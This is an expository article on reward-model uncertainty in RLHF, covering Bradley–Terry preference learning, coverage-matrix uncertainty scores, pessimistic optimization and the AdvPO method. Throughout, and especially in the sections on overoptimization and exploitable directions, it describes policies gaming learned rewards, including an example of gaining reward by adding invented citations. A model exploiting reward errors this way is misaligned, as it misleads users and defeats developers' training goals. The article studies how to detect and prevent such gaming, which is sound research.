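# Measuring reward-model uncertainty from preference data: single responses, prompt–response encodings or differences between responses

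## Reward models trained on comparisons and how their uncertainty is scored

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers of language models use it as a substitute for human judges. They fit the reward model to people's judgments of a limited sample of responses, then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses with high reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

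A reward model learns from a limited sample of human judgments, so its reward is probably a fair guide for responses much like the ones people judged, but may be close to arbitrary for responses unlike any of them. Several methods measure this uncertainty, and they differ in what they compare.

### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry model

People in these datasets mostly compare responses instead of grading them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries and responses from 21 language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. The resulting record contains the prompt x, the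 chosen response y_c and the rejected response y_r, but no absolute rating of either response. A preference dataset consists of many such records. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, the UltraFeedback training set, whose labels come from an AI judge, has about 62,000 records, and the set used for the Tulu 3 8B model has about 273,000.

To get from comparisons to a numerical reward, nearly everyone in this literature assumes the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 proposal for ranking items from paired contests. It makes the probability of preferring one response a logistic function of the gap between the two rewards:

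P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 gives a preference probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(gap) over the dataset. The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen response 2 points below. Pairs in the wrong order therefore account for most of the gradient.

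Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 5 to both rewards changes nothing, and the labels leave part of the reward function open.

### The embedding and the linear layer

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model by removing its output layer and attaching a new final layer that yields a single number. Just before that layer, the network has turned the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the embedding e(x,y). Its length is 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. The final layer is linear, which gives

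r(x,y) = θ·e(x,y),

with θ a vector of weights of the same length. For two responses to the same prompt, the gap in reward is then θ·(e(x,y_c) − e(x,y_r)). The bracket is the difference vector of the comparison. As Liu and colleagues point out, fitting θ becomes an ordinary logistic regression in which the difference vectors play the part of the inputs.

In practice, training adjusts the whole network, including the embedding. The mathematics of uncertainty is much easier if the embedding is held fixed and θ is the only unknown. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, say they make this assumption for simplicity. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, defend it by arguing that pretraining on huge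 text collections produces embeddings that carry over to many tasks, whereas θ is learned only from the preference data, so the unreliability of a reward should come mostly from θ.

That is plausible but depends on the embedding. In the *RewardUQ* experiments, methods that kept the language model frozen did markedly better when it had already been trained as a reward model than when it was a generic pretrained one. An uncertainty estimate computed from θ alone does not account for errors in the embedding.

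### Overoptimization and pessimism

Overoptimization means training a policy against a learned reward so much that true quality falls while the reward keeps rising. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives an example. Where a human-written summary was roughly that a 28-year-old man in San Jose would like to learn gymnastics, an overoptimized policy wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by a garbled, profane plea for help. It used much the same phrases in its summaries of a broken fridge and a quarrel over rent. Human labelers found that light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, their preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions and eventually became negatively correlated with them.

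Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without the expense of human labels. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the judges and labeled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold reward. One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. There the gold reward followed

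R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of responses has moved from the starting policy. This curve rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and then comes down. They settled on the form using runs up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict runs up to n = 60,000. The set-up is artificial, since a gold model is not a person, but the shape agrees with what the human labelers had found for summaries. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Nor does dropping the separate reward model make the problem go away: a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports overoptimization in methods that train the policy directly on preferences.

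A reward model that predicts held-out comparisons well can still fail in this way because optimization does not sample the model's errors evenly. Suppose the learned reward is too high for some responses and too low for others, with the errors averaging out over the dataset. A policy trained to maximize that reward will move toward the responses whose reward is too high. Liu and colleagues add that the policy's outputs change as it trains, so it may come to produce responses that were rare or absent in the preference data, where the learned reward has not been checked.

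RLHF has long used a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting policy as a safeguard. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty acted much like early stopping. It did not measurably increase gold reward at a given KL divergence from the starting policy, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty also applies to every departure from the starting policy, even toward responses that the preference data cover well.

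Pessimism is more selective. It means optimizing a low but plausible value of the reward, so that poorly covered responses lose out. In its simplest form the policy maximizes

r(x,y) − k·u(x,y),

where u(x,y) is the uncertainty of the reward and k sets the strength of the penalty. The theoretical case can be stark. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which picking the action with the highest estimated reward costs at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons one collects. A pessimistic choice on the same problem has a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, with n the number of comparisons. They built the problem to make the point, and it does not tell us how often real preference data look like that.

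All of this needs a value for u, which an ordinary reward model does not supply. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, stress that a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss returns only a single number. Training several reward models and using their disagreement would provide a value for u, but it multiplies the computation. Applying a formula to the embedding takes less computation. It requires one pass through the network and then on the order of d² multiplications, where d is now the length of the embedding. For a length of 4,096, that is about 17 million multiplications, which is little compared with running the language model itself.

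Papers also differ in the form of the penalty. *RewardUQ* uses bounds that lie a fixed multiple of the uncertainty u above and below the reward. Hahami and colleagues show that when the uncertainty is Gaussian, the penalty is u²/(2β), where β is the weight on the KL term, so the coefficient k is no longer a free choice. Either penalty will be poor if u is a poor estimate of the uncertainty.

### The uncertainty score

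The formula comes from a different problem. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) introduced LinUCB, an algorithm that picks which news article to show a visitor. Each candidate has a feature vector, and the algorithm assumes that the expected payoff, a click, is linear in it. From past clicks it estimates the weights, and for a new candidate with vector v it computes

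u(v) = √(vᵀA⁻¹v), with A = λI + the sum of aaᵀ over all data vectors a.

The coverage matrix A records how much data lies in each direction. The term λI, a small multiple of the identity matrix, keeps A invertible when there are fewer data vectors than dimensions. *Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) makes this point about the early rounds of the algorithm. The scored vector v is the one whose uncertainty we want to measure. LinUCB adds a multiple of u to the predicted payoff because it learns by trying uncertain articles, while pessimistic RLHF subtracts a multiple of u.

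Consider a two-dimensional example with λ = 1, in which 99 data vectors equal (1,0) and three equal (0,1). The matrix A then has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The vector (1,0) has a score of √(1/100) = 0.1, while (0,1) has a score of √(1/4) = 0.5, five times as high, because the data contain so little in that direction. Twelve more data vectors equal to (0,1) would lower its score to 0.25. With no data vectors in that direction, the score would be 1, which comes entirely from λ. The score is also proportional to the length of the scored vector, so (0,2) scores twice as high as (0,1).

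This calculation uses no labels, so flipping every preference in a dataset while keeping the embeddings fixed would leave A and every score unchanged. The score measures coverage, not whether the judges were careful or agreed with one another.

The link between coverage and error is a short piece of algebra. Write θ̂ for the estimated weights and θ* for the true ones. The error in the prediction for v is v·(θ̂ − θ*), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

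|v·(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ √((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀA(θ̂ − θ*)) × √(vᵀA⁻¹v).

The first factor does not depend on v, so if the data guarantee that it is small, the score bounds the error for every v up to a common multiple. *A Survey on Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (2015) states such a guarantee for LinUCB, with a multiple that depends on the number of rounds, the number of articles and the required confidence. The inequality holds for any positive definite A, but the claim that the first factor is small is statistical and depends on whether A describes the observations used to fit θ̂.

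That is hardly an issue for news articles, because each click belongs to one article, so articles both supply the data vectors and receive the scores. With preference data, each observation belongs to a pair of responses, while the policy produces one response at a time.

### Two choices, four combinations

To apply the formula to reward models, a designer must choose which vectors to build A from and which vector to score. In each case, the vector can be the embedding of a single response or a difference between two embeddings. The difference can be one response's embedding minus another's, or a response's embedding minus a baseline. The baseline is what the response's reward is measured against, either the embedding of a reference response or an average embedding.

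Published methods cover all four combinations. Zhang and colleagues build A from the embeddings of all chosen and rejected responses and score a single response. Their full method, AdvPO, instead scores the difference between the policy's average embedding and that of a set of reference responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also subtracts a reference vector, but builds its matrix from the model's responses before reinforcement learning. The Bayesian method in *RewardUQ* builds A from difference vectors but scores a single response. An exact version would give less weight to pairs with a lopsided predicted outcome, but *RewardUQ* omits these weights because they change whenever θ does. Zhu and colleagues build A from differences and subtract a baseline from what they score.

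| | Score a single response | Score a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Build A from single responses | Zhang and colleagues, basic score | Zhang and colleagues, AdvPO; *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* |
| Build A from differences | *RewardUQ*, Bayesian linear head | Zhu and colleagues |

The scores can differ widely. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose embeddings are (1,1) and (1,0), so the difference vector is (0,1). With one comparison between them and λ = 0.01, building A from the two single responses gives a score of 1.00 for the response (1,1) and 1.40 for the difference. Building A from the difference vector gives 10.05 for the response (1,1) and 1.00 for the difference. Reducing λ by a factor of 100 raises the 10.05 to roughly 100 but hardly changes the other three scores.

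The large score comes from the first coordinate, which is the same for both responses and so cancels in their difference. This coordinate might represent the topic of the prompt, since e(x,y) encodes the prompt along with the response. The 10.05 could be a fair warning that the data contain no information about that coordinate, or an artifact of scoring something that doesn't affect the choice between the two responses.

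A designer can measure the uncertainty of a reward model trained only on comparisons over single responses, over prompt and response encoded together, or over differences between responses. Which should the designer use, and does the choice change, on real preference data, which rewards a policy can safely optimize?

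## What comparison labels determine about a reward and what they leave open

Some of what comparison labels determine about a reward can be derived from the Bradley–Terry loss, without experiments. The loss fixes some properties of the reward and leaves others open. This applies to every method that trains on comparisons, whichever vectors it uses to measure uncertainty.

### The free level of each prompt

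Since only the gap between two rewards enters the loss, each prompt can have a shift of its own. Take any function c that depends on the prompt alone, and define r′(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x). Then

r′(x,y_c) − r′(x,y_r) = r(x,y_c) + c(x) − r(x,y_r) − c(x) = r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r).

The rewards r and r′ give the same predicted preferences and the same loss. The shift could be +5 for the question about the South African president and −40 for a request for a poem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes that the zero level of the reward is arbitrary for each prompt.

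For training a policy this freedom does no damage. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and proves that equivalent rewards have the same optimal policy. The policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

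where π_ref is the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), which cancels. The shift can still make training less stable, since without some normalization the gradient estimates may have high variance, but the optimum stays where it was.

The level matters to anyone who compares rewards across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, pooled the responses to 378 prompts, four per prompt, and kept the 30% with the highest reward. They then subtracted from each reward the average reward of other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. Because this is a shift c(x), it left every ranking within a prompt intact, but it replaced 23% to 50% of the kept responses. The average human helpfulness rating of the kept set fell for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points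 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Three of those six models had learned from pairwise preferences, and they lost 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their prompt levels evidently held useful information that the training objective did not require, presumably from the pretrained network or from patterns learned on other prompts. But differences in prompt level also accounted for 45% to 64% of the variance in these three models' rewards on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which average human ratings hardly differ between prompts.

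Absolute ratings would determine the level, and comparisons across prompts would help, but ordinary preference datasets contain neither. A squared-error loss on absolute ratings includes the squared difference between a prompt's average reward and its average rating, so it penalizes a shift in that prompt's rewards. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) let annotators compare responses to different prompts, which brings c(x) − c(x′) into the loss. They found that such comparisons made labeling more efficient.

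### The curvature of the loss

With a linear head and a fixed embedding, the gap for pair i is θ·d_i, where d_i is its difference vector. Write p_i = σ(θ·d_i) for the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. The loss on the pair is −log p_i. Its gradient with respect to θ is −(1 − p_i)d_i, and differentiating once more gives p_i(1 − p_i)d_i d_iᵀ. Summed over the dataset, the curvature of the loss is

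H(θ) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ.

For a unit vector v, vᵀHv = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)(v·d_i)² measures how sharply the loss curves as θ moves along v. The sharper the curve, the narrower the range of weights along v that fit the labels, and where the loss is flat, weights that differ only along v fit equally well. H is the Fisher information, and as Shen and colleagues note, its inverse approximates the covariance of the estimated θ when the sample is large. A Gaussian prior on θ with variance s² adds I/s² to H, so the λI in the coverage matrix can be read as a prior with variance 1/λ.

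The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the model assigns both responses the same reward, 0.20 at a gap of 1 and 0.045 at a gap of 3. A pair with a gap of 3 counts for less than a fifth as much as an even one, because its label is easy to predict and adds little information about the reward. Leaving these factors out gives Σ d dᵀ, which is the coverage matrix built from differences, without the λI term. If no gap exceeds 3 in size, the weighted curvature in any direction is between 0.045 and 0.25 times the unweighted curvature. Zhu and colleagues use this kind of argument to derive confidence bounds from the unweighted matrix.

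Flipping a preference leaves coverage unchanged because it turns d into −d and p into 1 − p, which changes neither d dᵀ nor p(1 − p). Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019) note in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* that comparing item i with item j is as informative as comparing j with i, and that comparing an item with itself gives no information. The labels can affect H only through the fitted θ, which sets the factors p(1 − p).

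### Directions that keep their starting value

If v·d_i = 0 for every training pair, moving θ to θ + tv leaves every gap unchanged for any t. Such a v is an undetermined direction. The gradient of the loss is a weighted sum of difference vectors and has no component along v, so plain gradient descent leaves the component of θ along v at its random initial value. Adding weight decay or a prior centered on zero will pull that component to zero. Optimizers that rescale each coordinate separately, such as Adam, can move it as a side effect, even though the training pairs provide no evidence about it.

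Two training runs can therefore agree on every comparison in the dataset and still assign different rewards to a new response. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, extend this point to nonlinear models. In these models, the gradient of the reward gap with respect to the parameters replaces the difference vector, and comparisons cannot identify a direction orthogonal to all those gradients, at least to first order. They also warn that if several parameter settings minimize the loss, which one training reaches may depend on the initialization and the optimizer.

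Theorists usually remove the ambiguity by convention. Kahle and colleagues set the reward of the last item to zero. Han and colleagues require the rewards for each prompt to sum to zero when every response has its own parameter. Liu and colleagues also allow a normalization, and otherwise advise interpreting a reward model only through its rankings. These conventions make the estimate unique, which is convenient for proofs, but they add no information about v.

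Coverage is also a matter of degree. A pair contributes (v·d)² to the unweighted matrix, so it takes 100 pairs that differ by 0.1 along v to match one pair that differs by 1. Han and colleagues note that if the candidates for a prompt are near-duplicates, some directions stay uncovered no matter how many labels are collected. In one of their simulations, they sampled the responses to compare from a starting policy that strongly favored a few of them. The resulting policy hardly improved as the number of labels grew, but it improved steadily when they chose pairs uniformly at random.

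### What single responses add to the matrix

A coverage matrix built from single responses receives e_c e_cᵀ + e_r e_rᵀ from each pair. Let m = (e_c + e_r)/2 be the midpoint of the pair, so that e_c = m + d/2 and e_r = m − d/2. Multiplying out, the cross terms cancel, and

e_c e_cᵀ + e_r e_rᵀ = ½ d dᵀ + 2 m mᵀ.

The matrix contains the information from the difference d at half weight, plus a term for the pair's midpoint m in embedding space. Adding the same vector to both embeddings changes m but not d, so the loss stays the same and the labels provide no information about the midpoint term. That term would belong in the matrix if judges had graded each response separately, because a regression of grades on embeddings has curvature proportional to Σ e eᵀ. With comparison data, any reason to include it must come from something other than this likelihood.

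The identity also limits how the two scores can disagree. Call the matrices A_d, for differences, and A_s, for single responses, both with the same λ. Then

A_s = ½A_d + ½λI + 2 Σ m mᵀ,

so A_s is at least half of A_d in every direction. For any scored vector, the score from single responses is then at most √2, or about 1.41, times the score from differences. There is no such limit the other way. Along an undetermined direction the score from differences stays at 1/√λ for a unit vector, while the score from single responses can fall as close to zero as one likes, given enough midpoints there.

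Both effects appear if we reuse the embeddings (1,1) and (1,0), now with 100 identical pairs and λ = 1, and again leave out the factors p(1 − p). Every difference vector is (0,1), and every midpoint is (1,½).

| Coverage matrix built from | Matrix | Score of (1,0) | Score of (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | [1, 0; 0, 101] | 1.0 | 0.0995 |
| Single responses | [201, 100; 100, 101] | 0.099 | 0.140 |

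The determinant of the lower matrix is 201 × 101 − 100² = 10,301. The diagonal entries of its inverse are 101/10,301 and 201/10,301, and their square roots are 0.099 and 0.140.

Along (0,1), where the two responses differ, the scores are close. The score from single responses is about 1.40 times the score from differences, close to √2, because d dᵀ enters the single-response matrix at half weight. Tuning the strength of the penalty could correct for a factor like that. Along (1,0), the scores differ tenfold, with 0.099 from single responses and 1.0 from differences. All 200 responses have a 1 in the first coordinate, so the single-response matrix gives low uncertainty there, even though no comparison has tested that coordinate's weight. The 1.0 is the standard deviation of the prior. With 10,000 pairs instead of 100, the 0.099 would drop to 0.010 and the 1.0 would stay the same.

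Restoring the factors p(1 − p) would leave the score of (1,0) at 1.0. If p were 1/2 for every pair, the 101 in the difference matrix would become 26, and the score of (0,1) would rise to 0.196.

### Comparisons as a graph

Removing the embedding shows how much of this depends on it. Suppose responses share no features, so each response has its own coordinate and its reward is a separate parameter. The comparisons form a graph, with a vertex for each response and an edge between any two that a judge compared. Each difference vector d has one +1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere, so the sum Σ d dᵀ is the graph's Laplacian matrix. Each diagonal entry is the number of comparisons that include a given response, and each off-diagonal entry is minus the number of comparisons between two responses.

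Say that judges compared A with B and B with C, once each. The Laplacian is

[1, −1, 0; −1, 2, −1; 0, −1, 1].

The matrix's rows sum to zero, so the comparisons leave the vector (1,1,1) undetermined, meaning that all three rewards can rise or fall by the same amount. They still determine the gap between A and C, which nobody compared directly, because it is the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. The variance of the A–C gap is the sum of the variances of those two gaps. When λ is negligible, its uncertainty score is √2 times that of a pair compared directly.

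If nobody compared a fourth response, D, with anything, it could have any reward. In general, there is one undetermined direction for each connected component, meaning each group of responses linked by comparisons. Three comparisons are enough to connect four responses, but Kahle and colleagues show why they must form a tree. If all three are used on the triangle A, B, C, then D is left out and the information matrix is singular.

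A finite estimate requires the comparison graph to be strongly connected, not just connected. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one response to another, cites this classical condition. If each edge is an arrow from winner to loser, the condition means that one can get from any item to any other by following arrows. If A won its only comparison, the loss keeps falling as A's reward goes to infinity, and only a prior or early stopping keeps the estimate finite. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), which is about ranking student essays, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues make a similar point that estimates from sparse graphs are unstable and a prior steadies them. They mention a rule of thumb from that field of roughly ten comparisons per piece of work.

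Preference datasets for language models are far sparser than that. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs from 6,089 conversations. If each prompt had exactly one pair, its graph would have two vertices and one edge, not connected to any other prompt's responses. The labels would then determine only the reward gap between those two responses. Any response that a policy wrote later would be an isolated vertex, and the labels would leave its reward undetermined.

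A reward model therefore generalizes across prompts only through shared features. If one pair differs in whether the response names a source, and a pair for another prompt differs in the same way, both comparisons help determine the same weight in θ. The reward is then determined if the difference vectors span the embedding space, which is a much easier condition to meet than having a connected graph. A dataset with 62,000 pairs, each for its own prompt, has 62,000 free levels if responses share no features, but an embedding of length 4,096 has at most 4,096 undetermined directions and may have none. *ResponseRank* cautions that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

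Shared features can determine the reward level of each prompt. A linear head can add a shift c(x) only by adding to its weights a vector v for which v·e(x,y) is the same for every response y to x. Such a v is orthogonal to every difference vector. If the difference vectors span the space, v must be zero, so the weights learned within prompts fully determine the head's reward level for each prompt. This might account for some of the useful prompt levels in the *Poolwise* experiments. However, setting prompt levels this way assumes that a feature is worth as much between two prompts as between two responses to one prompt, which comparisons within prompts cannot test.

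### Harmless and exploitable directions

If a direction v is undetermined, head weights θ and θ + tv fit the comparison labels equally well for any t. Moving from θ to θ + tv changes the reward of a response by t(v·e(x,y)). This can be a danger only if a policy can change v·e(x,y) by writing a different response to the same prompt.

A direction is harmless if responses to the same prompt cannot differ along it. For example, a coordinate that records only the prompt's topic, or the language the user wrote in, has the same value for every response to that prompt. Any weight on it shifts all the rewards for that prompt equally. This shift is the function c(x) described earlier, and it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so more data about the weight would not improve the policy.

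A direction is exploitable if v·e(x,y) varies among the responses that the policy could write but is equal within every training pair. For example, one coordinate might count citations, and the two responses in each training pair might always have the same number. If some pairs have none and others have five, single responses cover the coordinate well, but the labels give no information about its weight. If that weight started at 0.3 and stayed there, a policy could gain 3 points of reward by adding ten citations, real or invented. The Bradley–Terry model would then predict, without support from any label, that people prefer the response with the added citations 95% of the time.

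Weight decay would take that weight to zero, which removes the incentive but still leaves the reward model with no information about what people prefer. If people dislike invented citations, a policy that starts inventing them while improving something else loses no reward for doing so.

Both kinds of direction are orthogonal to every difference vector, so the difference vectors alone cannot distinguish them. Telling them apart requires other responses to the same prompts, for instance by sampling several per prompt from the current policy and checking whether v·e(x,y) varies among them. The result can change during training as the policy starts to produce new responses.

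In the worked example, (1,0) could be either kind. If the first coordinate encodes the topic, it cancels between any two responses to the prompt, and the score of 1.0 reflects uncertainty that cannot affect the policy's choice. If the coordinate counts citations, the policy could write a response with embedding (3,0), which differs from (1,0) by (2,0). The matrix built from differences gives that change an uncertainty of 2.0, while the matrix built from single responses gives it only 0.198 because it includes 200 responses, even though all of them had exactly one citation.

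## The case for measuring coverage over individual responses

A coverage matrix built from single responses can assign low uncertainty to a feature that no comparison has tested. There are still good reasons to use such a matrix, as several methods do.

### One response, one penalty

Most RLHF runs train the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes responses more likely when their reward is higher than expected. PPO needs one number for each response, so a penalty for uncertainty has to end up attached to a response too. Hahami and colleagues give this a general form. They replace the single reward with a probability distribution over the reward of one response, and show that a pessimistic policy should then maximize

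r̃(x,y) = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

minus the usual KL penalty. The average E runs over the distribution, and β is the weight on the KL term. Suppose that eight of ten reward models give a response 2 points and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2, but with β = 1 the adjusted reward is −0.46, because the two low scores dominate. As β shrinks, the adjusted reward approaches the lowest score, −2. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the uncertainty affects the policy only through one adjusted number per response.

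A set of reward models, called an ensemble, can supply that distribution, but it takes a lot of memory and its variance estimates are noisy. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance estimated from K models at √(2/(K − 1)), which is 100% for three models and 71% for five. A score computed from the embedding has no such sampling noise and works with an existing reward model. A developer inverts the coverage matrix once, before policy training.

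The remaining premise is that an unfamiliar embedding signals an unreliable reward. Zhang and colleagues support this with research on networks' last layers. In some experiments, refitting only a network's last layer on a small dataset without misleading correlations made the network much more robust. In others, a language model fine-tuned on noisy labels still classified well after researchers fitted its last layer to correct labels. Both results support the view that most of the error in a reward comes from the last layer's weights. If so, the embedding can be used to measure how similar a response is to those in the preference data.

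### The theorem behind AdvPO

Zhang and colleagues turn this idea into a bound. Write r* for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one. The coverage matrix is A_s, which counts every chosen and every rejected response. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability 1 − δ,

|r*(x,y) − r̂(x,y)| ≤ b√(e(x,y)ᵀA_s⁻¹e(x,y)) + constant.

The multiplier b depends on the dataset and typically grows as δ shrinks. The theorem assumes an infinitely wide network with a positive definite neural tangent kernel, a matrix that compares inputs by the gradients they produce in the network.

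The proof has two parts. One shows that the fitted weights θ̂ lie close to the true weights θ*, in the sense that

√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀA_s(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ b.

The other converts this region into a bound on the reward, using the same Cauchy–Schwarz step as LinUCB. The assumption of infinite width is used only there. With it, Zhang and colleagues write the true reward as θ*·e(x,y) plus a term for errors in the embedding, and bound that term by a constant. Since the constant is the same for every response, they drop it when comparing uncertainties, although the embedding error can differ between responses.

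*Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, the NeurIPS 2024 version by Zhang, Ton and colleagues, keeps the theorem, matrix and proof the same. It adds correlation figures, larger ensembles and a test with smaller models to the experiments.

### The objective and its reference responses

The simplest use of the score is to subtract a multiple of it from each response's reward. AdvPO, short for Adversarial Policy Optimization, instead looks for the worst plausible weights for the policy as a whole. For a given policy, let g be the average embedding of its responses minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses. AdvPO solves

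max over policies, min over θ of g·θ − β·KL,

where θ must satisfy √((θ − θ̂)ᵀA_s(θ − θ̂)) ≤ b. The inner minimum has a closed form. The worst weights are

θ_low = θ̂ − b·A_s⁻¹g / √(gᵀA_s⁻¹g),

and with them the policy's advantage over the references falls from g·θ̂ to g·θ̂ − b√(gᵀA_s⁻¹g). Training then proceeds much as usual, with θ_low·e(x,y) as the reward of each response.

For example, take a diagonal coverage matrix with entries 100 and 4, and let b = 1. If the policy has moved away from the references by g = (0,1), the search lowers the second weight by 0.5 and leaves the first unchanged. A response with embedding (3,2) then loses 1 point of reward, while one with embedding (3,−1) gains 0.5 because its second component is opposite in sign to the policy's shift. Subtracting each response's own uncertainty score would instead have lowered their rewards by 1.04 and 0.58 points. So the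 size and even the sign of AdvPO's penalty on each response depend on the policy's average shift from the references.

Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO's penalty is less conservative than penalizing each response separately, because the length of an average vector is at most the average of the lengths. If half of a policy's responses differ from their references by (0,1) and half by (0,−1), then the average difference g is zero and AdvPO applies no penalty, while separate penalties on those differences would average 0.5. The lemma does not show that the smaller penalty is better, and a policy that exploits one error on some prompts and the opposite error on others would escape AdvPO's penalty.

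The reference responses can be any acceptable answers, such as responses that people preferred or responses from the policy before reinforcement learning. Without them, g is just the policy's average embedding, much of which may be common to all responses. The search would then use its limited budget to lower every reward together, and the policy would learn nothing from that. Zhang and colleagues instead justify references by arguing that they steer the policy in a good direction as long as their average true reward is positive. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that condition has no fixed meaning, because adding a constant to every true reward leaves all preferences unchanged.

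### Experiments with AdvPO

Zhang and colleagues first tested the score where they knew the true reward. They trained gold reward models from 13-billion-parameter language models on two datasets: Anthropic HH, which has 170,000 dialogues with an assistant, and TL;DR, which has summaries of Reddit posts. They used the gold models to relabel half of each dataset, then randomly mislabeled 30% of the pairs. Proxy reward models trained from LLaMA-7B on these labels reached validation accuracies of 69% and 76%. The team then ran PPO against the proxies for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty, to provoke as much overoptimization as possible. Every ten steps, they logged responses and computed the gold reward, the proxy reward and the uncertainty.

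The gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward kept climbing, and the uncertainty generally rose as the two diverged. For comparison, they measured the disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models, which together are roughly as large as one 7B model, and among three 7B models. Zhang and colleagues report these correlations between uncertainty and the gap between proxy and gold reward:

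| Uncertainty measure | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Single-response score, one 7B model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Disagreement of three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Disagreement of three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

Using five 3B models did not fix the failure on TL;DR, but the single-response score still rose with the gap between proxy and gold reward when both the policy and the reward model had only 3 billion parameters. A Gaussian process, which also measures similarity to single training responses, did about as well on Anthropic HH. On TL;DR, however, its uncertainty rose between steps 100 and 500, when proxy and gold reward still agreed.

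Correlations of 0.98 and above are easy to overread because they appear to compare averages at successive stages of training, and both the gap and the uncertainty rise over a run. Anything else that rises steadily during PPO, perhaps response length, would also correlate with the gap. Penalizing individual responses is harder, because it requires distinguishing the overrated responses from the others at the same stage of training. The score also can't detect the damage from the flipped labels, because it uses no labels and measures how far the policy has drifted from the data.

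AdvPO prevented the collapse in this setting. Its gold reward stayed high, its KL divergence stayed small and the uncertainty of its responses stayed stable.

For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the original human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order. If its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie, three people voted. For each comparison, the table gives the left-hand method's win percentage minus its loss percentage.

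| Comparison | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Separate penalties vs. PPO | +6.5 | +20 |
| Separate penalties vs. three-model 3B ensemble | +8.5 | +38 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO | +11 | +57 |
| AdvPO vs. separate penalties | +11.5 | +37 |
| AdvPO vs. three-model 7B ensemble | +7.4 | +27 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with references | +10 | +16 |
| AdvPO vs. AdvPO without references | +6 | +57 |

"Separate penalties" subtracts the plain single-response score from each reward, which makes it the purest test of the idea. It beat PPO on both datasets. The margin on TL;DR is a little over twice its standard error, but the margin on Anthropic HH is 6.5 points with a standard error of about 5.5, so it could easily be chance.

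The reference responses account for a large part of AdvPO's success on TL;DR. Giving PPO the same references cut AdvPO's lead from 57 points to 16, and AdvPO without them lost to the full version by as much as plain PPO did. The references mattered less on Anthropic HH, where their quality varies. The strongest version of the method scores the policy's difference from a reference, even though it builds its matrix from single responses.

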